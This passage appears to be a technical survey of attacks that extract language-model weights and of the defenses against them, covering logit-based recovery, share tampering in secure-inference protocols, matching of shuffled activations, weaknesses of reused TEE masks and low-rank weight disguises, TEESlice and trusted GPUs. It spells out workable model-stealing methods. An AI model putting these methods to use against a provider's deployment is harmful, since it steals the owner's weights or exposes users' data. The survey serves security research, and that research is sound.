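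A milder measure is to forbid logit bias and log probabilities in the same request. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack cost a tenth as much with both. OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped returning log probabilities for the words of the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the high cost of working without log probabilities, and they doubted this would last. One person can recover the space of a model's outputs and publish it, and then everyone else needs only about h scores to work out a complete output. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width h of 4,096, that is about a 24th of the scores in a complete output.

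Limiting the number of scores a customer can obtain for one prompt has several problems. The limit must not depend on the true width, or it would reveal it. An attacker can open many accounts, so the provider would also have to record queries and pool them across accounts. That record is a privacy risk. The provider could instead try to detect suspicious patterns of queries, but researchers have broken many earlier detectors.

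Khilar's results show that it takes much less noise in the logits to spoil the recovered matrix than to hide the width, but noise also makes the logits less useful to honest customers. A model whose logits fill the whole output space, such as a byte-level model, would stop the attack completely, but Finlayson and colleagues note that the provider would have to train it from scratch.

Recent papers disagree about how many services still return scores. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider giving access to log probabilities at the time, for a handful of models and only through workarounds. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, write in passing that many frontier services expose the top 20 logits. The two groups may have counted different services and models. Such counts also go out of date quickly, because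 OpenAI has changed what it returns at least twice since 2023.

Recovering the weights depends less on how many scores each answer contains than on whether the observer can get scores for the same set of more than h tokens under many prompts. A list of the 20 highest scores is not enough, because the top tokens change from prompt to prompt, leaving most of the output matrix empty. If customers can also adjust the scores of chosen tokens, they can fill the gaps, and the method recovers W up to an invertible matrix, as it did in 2024. Without that setting, the closest result is the repeated sampling of Ellis and colleagues, which gave only a rough estimate of the width. The observer also learns nothing about the rows of W for tokens that never appear. Under any of these arrangements, recovering W up to a rotation remains infeasible at commercial widths unless someone finds a faster way to fit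 the ellipsoid.

Logits can expose a customer's data even when the weights are safe. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed images to three open vision-language models, asked whether a certain object was present, and trained linear classifiers on the highest logits of the one-word answer. With only the logits for "yes" and "no", the classifiers could detect little beyond what affected the answer, such as how blurred the image was. With more logits, they could also predict an object's size and material when the question had mentioned only its color and shape.

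## Hiding the activations: shares, shuffling and masks

To solve for a layer's weights, an observer needs the layer's true inputs and the matching outputs, with the entries of both in a consistent order. The model's owner has to return an answer but can try to hide the activations inside the model. Some designs split every activation into random parts, others shuffle its entries or add random numbers to it, and the strictest keep it inside protected hardware.

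### Secret shares

Most secure inference protocols split each activation into two secret shares, which add up to the activation modulo a fixed number. The client holds one share and the server holds the other. With the modulus 17, the activation 5 might become 12 for the client and 10 for the server, because 12 + 10 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. The client's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16 whatever the activation is, so the client learns nothing about the activation from it.

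A linear layer can be applied to each share separately, since the weights times the two shares add up to the weights times the activation. The server multiplies its own share in the clear and the client's share under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. For a ReLU, the client and server typically run a garbled circuit, a cryptographic method for computing a function of both their inputs without revealing either input.

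A client that follows the rules never sees an activation pair. Many protocols assumed that clients would follow the rules, and *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed how much their protection depended on that assumption. A client can add a number to its own share without the server noticing, which changes the activation by the same amount. Suppose the activation is -3, which a ReLU would turn into 0. If the client adds 100 to its share before the ReLU and subtracts 100 from its share of the result, the ReLU receives 97 and leaves it unchanged, and the final value is -3. This removes the nonlinear step, so the output is a linear function of the weights again.

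Canceling every ReLU at once would reveal only the product of all the weight matrices, so the client also has to separate the layers. Lehmkuhl and colleagues' attack did this with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's inputs and final outputs, and it worked on much deeper networks.

*SEEK* (2022) attacks the same kind of protocol when the service returns only a class label. The client alters an intermediate value and observes whether the label changes. Each test gives very little information, but the attack still recovers the parameters of every layer accurately. It handles each layer independently, so several clients could divide the work.

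### What Muse and SIMC changed

Muse still assumes that the server follows the protocol, because a reputable company maintains the server, whereas there may be thousands of clients and anyone can be one. To catch a client that alters its shares, the server picks a secret number α, and the parties hold shares of each activation x and of a check value, αx.

With the modulus 17 and α = 3, an activation of 5 has the check value 3 × 5 = 15. A client that adds 2 to the activation must also add 6 to the check value, but it cannot work out the 6 without knowing α. A random guess has a 1 in 17 chance of succeeding, and real protocols make this chance much smaller by using a far larger modulus. Muse gives the client the encoded inputs for each garbled circuit only if the client's shares pass this check.

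Muse does most of its extra cryptographic work in advance. Its online phase, which starts when the client's input arrives, is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of an equivalent protocol that trusts the client, and sends 1.4 times as much data. Overall, Muse is 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that resist dishonest clients. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that Muse's overhead is at least 15 times that of DELPHI, a similar protocol that trusts the client. This is probably compatible with Muse's online figures, because those leave out the work done in advance.

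Nearly 99% of Muse's communication comes from the nonlinear layers, according to Xu and colleagues. SIMC, which Chandran and colleagues presented in 2022, therefore keeps Muse's linear layers and simplifies the garbled circuit. Muse multiplies by α inside the circuit, which takes a lot of communication because circuits operate on single bits. SIMC moves the multiplications out of the circuit and adds a lightweight test that forces the client to enter its true shares.

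For κ-bit numbers and a security parameter λ, this cuts the main terms of the communication per ReLU from 190κλ + 232κ² to 4κλ + 6κ². With κ = 40 and λ = 128, that is a drop from about 1.34 million bits to 30,000, not counting the circuit's logic gates. Xu and colleagues report that SIMC reduces total communication by 28 to 33 times for common activation functions and runs at least four times as fast as Muse overall.

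The SIMC 2.0 protocol simplifies the circuit further. ReLU(t) equals t multiplied by 1 if t is positive and by 0 otherwise, so the circuit only has to determine the sign, which makes it about two thirds smaller. With faster linear layers as well, the protocol ran 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC on networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet.

*SEEK* instead suggests running the whole network under fully homomorphic encryption or in a garbled circuit. This way, the number of messages between the parties does not grow with the network's depth, and the client has no chance to alter intermediate values. If any of these protocols works as intended, the client learns only the model's final output, so it is limited to attacks that use only that output.

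### Shuffled activations

Nonlinear steps are slow to compute on shares, so some protocols shuffle the entries of the activations and let the client compute these steps on the unencrypted values. ReLU and GELU treat each entry separately, so the client can apply them in any order and the server can then restore the original order. Softmax and layer normalization combine the entries of a row, but shuffling within the row only shuffles the result in the same way, and the shuffling adds no communication in any of these cases.

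The server draws a new order for every query and every layer. Li and colleagues showed in their attack on GPT-2 and Pythia-70m that the client does not need to recover this order. The designers of these protocols had concluded that recovering it was impractical, because a vector of 100 entries has more than 10^157 possible orders.

Shuffling changes the positions of the numbers but not their values. For example, the activation (0.31, -1.20, 2.05) might arrive as (2.05, 0.31, -1.20), and a nearly identical one, (0.32, -1.21, 2.04), as (-1.21, 2.04, 0.32). The client can match each number to the closest one in the other vector, which rearranges the second as (2.04, 0.32, -1.21). Both vectors are now in the same order, although the client still doesn't know what that order is.

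Li and colleagues use a standard algorithm for assignment problems to find the matching with the smallest sum of squared differences. Sorting both vectors would give the same matching, because the sum is always smallest when the numbers are paired by rank.

Once all the vectors at each layer share one order, least squares gives the weights as before. The rows and columns of the recovered matrix are in an unknown order, but the next layer's matrix has the matching order on its input side. The two reorderings cancel, so the recovered network computes the same function as the original.

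The matching works only if the activations are nearly identical. A client cannot make small changes to a text prompt, since a language model accepts only whole tokens, but the encrypted arithmetic introduces small differences in the activations. The protocol stores activations as fixed-point numbers, by default with 18 binary places, and the rounding after each multiplication can be off by one unit in the last place. This random error of about 0.000004 makes the activations differ slightly each time the same prompt is run.

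Li and colleagues tested the matching on the two linear layers in the feedforward part of each model, at 14, 16 and 18 binary places.

| Layer | Inputs matched, 14 places | Outputs matched, 14 places | Inputs matched, 18 places | Outputs matched, 18 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, 512 to 2,048 | 508 | 1,996 | 512 | 2,046 |
| Pythia-70m, 2,048 to 512 | 2,004 | 504 | 2,046 | 511 |
| GPT-2, 768 to 3,072 | 756 | 3,052 | 766 | 3,070 |
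| GPT-2, 3,072 to 768 | 3,056 | 762 | 3,070 | 764 |

The paper reports that fewer than 2% of entries are mismatched at every precision, but the first row has 52 mismatches among 2,048 outputs at 14 places, or 2.5%. The mismatches cause little error because they occur only between entries with almost the same value. The mean squared error of the matched vectors was between about 10^-9 and 10^-6, except for one set of inputs, which had no error.

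### How good the recovered weights are

The attack on GPT-2 used 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 queries, which is 16 times the largest layer dimension. The paper prints 49,512, which looks like two swapped digits. Li and colleagues estimate the cost at under one dollar for either model, but they base this on the price of an ordinary commercial service, and a provider of encrypted inference would presumably charge more.

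Nearly identical inputs make the matching possible, but they also make the regression poorly conditioned. The researchers dropped every singular value smaller than the largest one divided by a threshold, and tried five thresholds on one layer of Pythia-70m.

| Threshold | Error in the recovered weights |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0174 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0171 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0153 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0161 |
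| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0183 |

A low threshold discards directions that still carry information about the weights, while a high one keeps directions in which numerical error dominates. Li and colleagues used 10,000,000 throughout. They could choose it by comparing the results with the true weights, which an attacker does not have. However, a wrong guess would add little error, since the largest of the five errors is only about 20% larger than the smallest.

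Lower precision sometimes gave better weights, even though it made the matching worse. With 14 binary places the repeated activations differ more from each other, which makes the regression less sensitive to numerical error.

Errors were generally larger for GPT-2 than for Pythia-70m and grew with a layer's input width. They ranged from 0.021 to 0.077 across the 3,072-to-768 layers of GPT-2's twelve blocks. The paper calls these figures an L1 norm, which is normally a sum, but they are probably averages per weight. If 0.03 were a sum over a layer's 2.4 million weights, the average error would be about 0.00000001, which is close to the rounding error of a 32-bit number and would not affect the model's predictions.

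Li and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of text from Wikipedia, and found that the predictions got worse. Lower perplexity means the model predicts each next token better.

| Weights | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered, then fine-tuned | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The fine-tuning took at most six minutes and brought both copies close to the originals, but the paper doesn't report how the originals score after the same fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning text resembled the test text, the originals would have improved too, and the copies would still be somewhat behind. The experiment still shows that shuffling does not protect the weights of models this size. Li and colleagues expect recovery to be less accurate for larger models, which they did not test.

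Some protocols also encrypt the multiplications between activations inside attention, so the client no longer sees the input and output of each attention matrix. The client can still solve for products of these matrices, and a copy of the model that uses the products works equally well. For the product of the value and output matrices, the errors stayed below 0.005 for Pythia-70m but reached 0.14 for GPT-2. The product of the query and key matrices has 768 × 768 = 589,824 unknowns for each of GPT-2's attention heads, and Li and colleagues left solving for it to later work.

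### Is hiding one side of each layer enough?

Li and colleagues suggest two defenses. The first is to add noise, which makes the matching less accurate, but too much noise makes the model worse. The second is to encrypt layer normalization while leaving softmax and GELU to the client. Encrypting layer normalization adds little overhead and would hide either the input or the output of every linear layer in a block, which they say makes recovering the weights impossible.

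A client that sees only a single layer's outputs cannot recover its exact weights, but it can still learn a lot about some weights. Take a layer with one input, two outputs, weights (2, 3) and biases (1, 0). The inputs 1 and 2 give the outputs (3, 3) and (5, 6), which differ by (2, 3). The client learns that the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3, but not their scale, because the weights (4, 6) with the inputs 0.5 and 1 give the same outputs.

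The same happens in GPT-2's 768-to-3,072 layers, whose inputs would be hidden and whose outputs the client needs to compute GELU. The outputs lie in a 768-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space, or one dimension fewer after subtracting their average. Varied outputs therefore reveal the weights up to an unknown 768-by-768 matrix, just as logits reveal the final projection. That matrix has 589,824 entries, so the number of unknowns would fall by about three quarters from the layer's 2,359,296 weights. If the client also sees the queries, keys and values, the layer that produces them leaks in the same way, because it has 2,304 outputs for 768 inputs.

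The layers that write to the residual stream leak much less. The client still sees their inputs but not their outputs, so it has no direct equation for their weights.

Nobody has tested how much of this a client could extract from shuffled activations. The vectors it can match all come from repeating one prompt, and they may differ by no more than the rounding errors in the outputs. Those errors point in every direction and could hide the 768-dimensional structure. Carlini and colleagues fitted a sphere to remove more of the ambiguity for the final projection, but that would be even harder here because nearly identical vectors cover only a tiny patch of the sphere. Hiding one side of each layer may therefore be a good defense in practice, but the claim of impossibility needs a proof that accounts for the visible outputs.

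### One-time masks

A TEE can also hide an activation x from the GPU by adding a random vector r, called a mask, and sending x + r. The GPU computes W(x + r) = Wx + Wr, and the TEE subtracts Wr to recover Wx. For example, suppose the arithmetic is modulo 17, the weight is 3, the activation is 5 and the mask is 12. The TEE sends 5 + 12 = 17, which is 0 modulo 17, and the GPU returns 3 × 0 = 0. The TEE then subtracts 3 × 12 = 36, which is 2 modulo 17, and gets -2, which is 15 modulo 17, the correct product of 3 and 5.

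If r is uniformly random and the TEE never reuses it, x + r reveals nothing about x. In Slalom, the GPU knows the weights, and the masks protect only the customer's data. Designs that also protect the weights combine masks with a disguised weight matrix. For example, TransLinkGuard stores a matrix with its rows in a secret order. The TEE must reorder each activation before the GPU can use it, and adds a mask so that the GPU cannot infer the secret order from the result.

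As with random noise on the weights, the difficulty is removing the mask, because computing Wr takes as much work as computing Wx.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured this overhead in a design like TransLinkGuard. The last matrix of each feedforward layer in Llama-3-8B takes up 224 MB as 32-bit integers, more than the 128 MB of protected memory in older SGX processors and many client machines. The multiplication alone took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token across all 32 layers.

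With a 128-token prompt, fresh masks delayed the first token by 187 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds when the TEE combined masks it had prepared in advance. Overall, fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower. The test program used a single processor thread, so a better implementation would probably narrow the gap. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Saini and colleagues estimated nearly one second per layer and up to 32 seconds per token. The per-token estimate assumes 32 layers, but the model has 126, so two minutes would be closer.

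A device could prepare many masks and their products with the weights while idle, then use each mask once. It would still do the same number of multiplications, only earlier, and would have to store the results. In Llama-3-8B, one mask and its product with the weights contain 14,336 + 4,096 numbers, or about 74 KB per layer and 2.4 MB for all 32 layers. A TEE with 128 MB could hold enough for 56 tokens if it stored nothing else. It could keep more masks encrypted in ordinary memory, but a long conversation would still use them up quickly.

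### Why a small set of masks fails

Because of these limits, some designers prepare a few masks and add them together in random proportions. The TEE can then calculate the effect of each new mask from the stored ones, without another large multiplication. With ten stored masks, Saini and colleagues measured 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer, both about 300 times less than with fresh masks.

The sums look new every time but lie in a space of at most ten dimensions, while an activation in this part of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries. Suppose an activation has three entries and every mask is a multiple of (1, 1, 0). The masks then never hide the third entry or the difference between the first two. The proof that a one-time mask reveals nothing requires every mask to be independent of all the others, so it does not apply here. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed that masks drawn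 from a small fixed set do not keep a model's weights secret, however the device combines them.

Masks on the weights themselves have the same weakness. A TEE can add a low-rank matrix to W before giving it to the GPU, since correcting for a product of two narrow matrices takes little computation. ArrowCloak uses the version that needs the least computation, adding a different multiple of one shared direction to each weight vector. Its designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors.

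Liu and colleagues found that ArrowCloak's security argument was flawed, as a similar argument for BAYHENN had been. A proof would have to show that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but the designers only rewrote their equations to resemble that problem. The equations also mismatched two scales after rounding, and the supposedly random matrices in them depended on the owner's weights.

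A higher-rank mask gives limited protection and requires more computation. When Liu and colleagues raised the rank from 64 to 512 on BERT-base, the copy's agreement with the original fell from 95.53% to 48.05%. But their attack still matched every disguised weight vector to its public counterpart at ranks up to 256, and 99.98% of them at 512. For a 768-by-768 layer, a rank-512 correction takes 2 × 768 × 512 = 786,432 multiplications per token, so the TEE would do fewer multiplications by computing the layer itself, which takes 589,824.

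Zhou and colleagues generalized this result to combinations of four disguises that need little computation: reordering, scaling, low-rank masks, and sparse masks, which change only a few weights. All four leave much of each weight vector's direction intact, at least outside the masked directions. An attacker who has the public model the owner started from, and records several disguised versions of the weights, can use this to build an accurate copy. The copy is approximate because the last step is fine-tuning on a small amount of data, but the attack defeated several recently published defenses.

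Zhou and colleagues also propose two new disguises that mix the weights more thoroughly. On average, these reduced the copies' accuracy to that of a copy made by an attacker who sees only the model's answers. They tested the new disguises only against their existing attack, without adapting it, and say they do not claim that the disguises are secure in general.

*Amulet* (2025) replaces the weights W_i of layer i with Q_{i-1}^-1 W_i Q_i, where the Q matrices are random, invertible and known only to the TEE. Layer i outputs its activation multiplied by Q_i, and the Q_i^-1 in the next layer's weights cancels this factor, so the TEE does not have to undo the multiplication after every linear layer. The nonlinear layers need further random matrices. The user knows the model's first input and can choose it freely, so *Amulet* also adds a fresh mask to that input.

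### Masks that protect the user

Masks can also protect a user from the model's owner. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that runs its own model on its own GPU, so the users' prompts need protection but the weights don't. An attack reconstructed almost 80% of a prompt from unmasked activations, but with masks it recovered about as much as an unrelated prompt would reveal.

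Slalom's masks work on whole numbers modulo a prime, so the model's weights and activations must first be rounded, which reduces accuracy. Batan Arachchige and colleagues keep floating-point numbers and add normally distributed noise, which loses precision in a different way. If a mask is about 1,000 times as large as the activation, their sum keeps about ten fewer of the activation's 24 significant bits, and subtracting the mask's effect does not restore them. The researchers therefore derived a bound on the error and chose the noise so that the model's answers stayed the same.

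The noise is too small for a full proof of privacy. Their guarantee covers one GPU operation, but each prompt passes through many, and they acknowledge that covering all of them would take an overwhelming amount of noise. Their case for privacy beyond that one operation relies on the failure of their reconstruction attack.

On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, SpliTEE was nearly twice as fast as running the complete model inside Intel's TDX, and up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom for language models. A twofold speedup is modest for a design that has to expose masked activations to the GPU. It is much smaller than the 37- to 76-fold slowdowns that Zhang and colleagues measured with SGX, partly because newer TEEs can hold a whole model in protected memory.

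### Shielding whole blocks

Keeping a block of several layers and the nonlinear functions between them in the TEE defeats the methods for recovering a single layer, but the TEE then has to do all of the block's computation. If the TEE is 50 times slower than the GPU and the block contains a tenth of the model's computation, the whole model takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 times as long to run as it would on the GPU alone.

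This protection is also weaker than it looks, because the attacker may not need exact weights. In the TEESlice paper, Li and colleagues (not the group that studied shuffling) tested five existing ways of dividing a model, which keep the deep layers, the shallow layers, the intermediate layers, the largest weights or the nonlinear layers in the TEE. The attackers had a public model similar to the owner's and could make queries amounting to less than 1% of the training data. Their copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model. Copies of an unprotected model were 4.57 times as accurate, so the worst of the five designs gave almost no protection.

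This happened because the owners had trained the whole model on private data before deciding which part to shield, so information from that data had spread through all the layers. Shielding more layers would help, but the right number depended on the model and the data set, and finding it by trial and error was impractical.

### Training the private part separately

With TEESlice, the owner divides the model before training on the private data. The owner keeps a public pre-trained network unchanged as the backbone and trains only small additional pieces, called slices. The backbone runs on the GPU, where its weights need no protection because they are already public. The slices stay in the TEE. To make them small enough, the owner starts with large slices and removes parts as long as the accuracy loss stays below a chosen limit.

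Li and colleagues report that this approach is as secure as shielding the whole model, with a tenth of the computation and no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. eNNclave, which also relies on a public network, was much less accurate than the owner's model. For language models, the slices are LoRA adapters.

The slices' activations still need protection. The GPU computes the backbone's activations in the clear, and if a slice is a single linear layer with a visible output, an observer can solve for it like any other linear layer. Li and colleagues therefore use cryptographic methods alongside the TEE.

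This approach suits the common case in which a company adapts an open model to its own task, because few outputs of a public backbone are secret. It does not help an owner who has trained an entire model from scratch. A company adapting an open model still has to train the slices in place of an ordinary fine-tuned model, and cannot add the protection to a fine-tuned model it already has.

### GPUs with a trusted mode

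A GPU with its own trusted mode keeps all the weights and activations in protected hardware, so the model does not need to be divided. The reported slowdown on an NVIDIA H100 was between 4% and 21%. This is the simplest defense against every attack that uses activation pairs, if the hardware is available and secure.

Few GPUs support the feature. Batan Arachchige and colleagues say only one high-end GPU has it, but Zhou and colleagues, writing in the same month, mention two NVIDIA generations, Hopper and Blackwell. An owner who ships a model to ordinary devices therefore cannot rely on it.

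Security is harder to judge independently because, as Batan Arachchige and colleagues note, NVIDIA has published few details. They also cite reports that the GPU does not encrypt its memory, whereas processor-based TEEs encrypt theirs to resist physical attacks. Someone who owns the device and can tamper with the hardware might therefore have a way to attack it that a remote attacker lacks.

### What each defense leaves unknown

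The defenses differ most in what an observer still cannot learn after collecting as much data as they like.

| Defense | What the observer sees | What stays unknown | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with check values (Muse, SIMC) | Random shares and the final output | Weights and activations | Muse's online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than without the checks |
| Shuffled activations | All values, in changing orders | Only the order of rows and columns, apart from numerical error | No extra communication |
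| Shuffled activations with encrypted layer normalization | One side of each linear layer | Exact weights, though wide outputs can reveal much about them | A slight delay, which nobody has measured |
| Fresh masks with disguised weights | Masked activations and disguised weights | Activations, and the weights if the disguise holds | 37 to 55 times slower than reused masks |
| Masks from a small fixed set | Activations with predictable noise | Nothing lasting in the designs tested | 3.61 seconds to the first token for Llama-3-8B |
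| Separately trained slices (TEESlice) | The public backbone | The private slices | A tenth of the computation of full shielding |
| Trusted GPU | The final output | Weights and activations | 4 to 21% lower speed on an H100 |

The overheads in the last column are measured against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Muse's factor of two is relative to a fully encrypted protocol, which is already tens of times slower than one that lets the client compute nonlinear steps. The baseline for the masks in Saini and colleagues' tests is similarly slow. Even with reused masks, Llama-3-8B produced 18 tokens a second, compared with 240 without protection.
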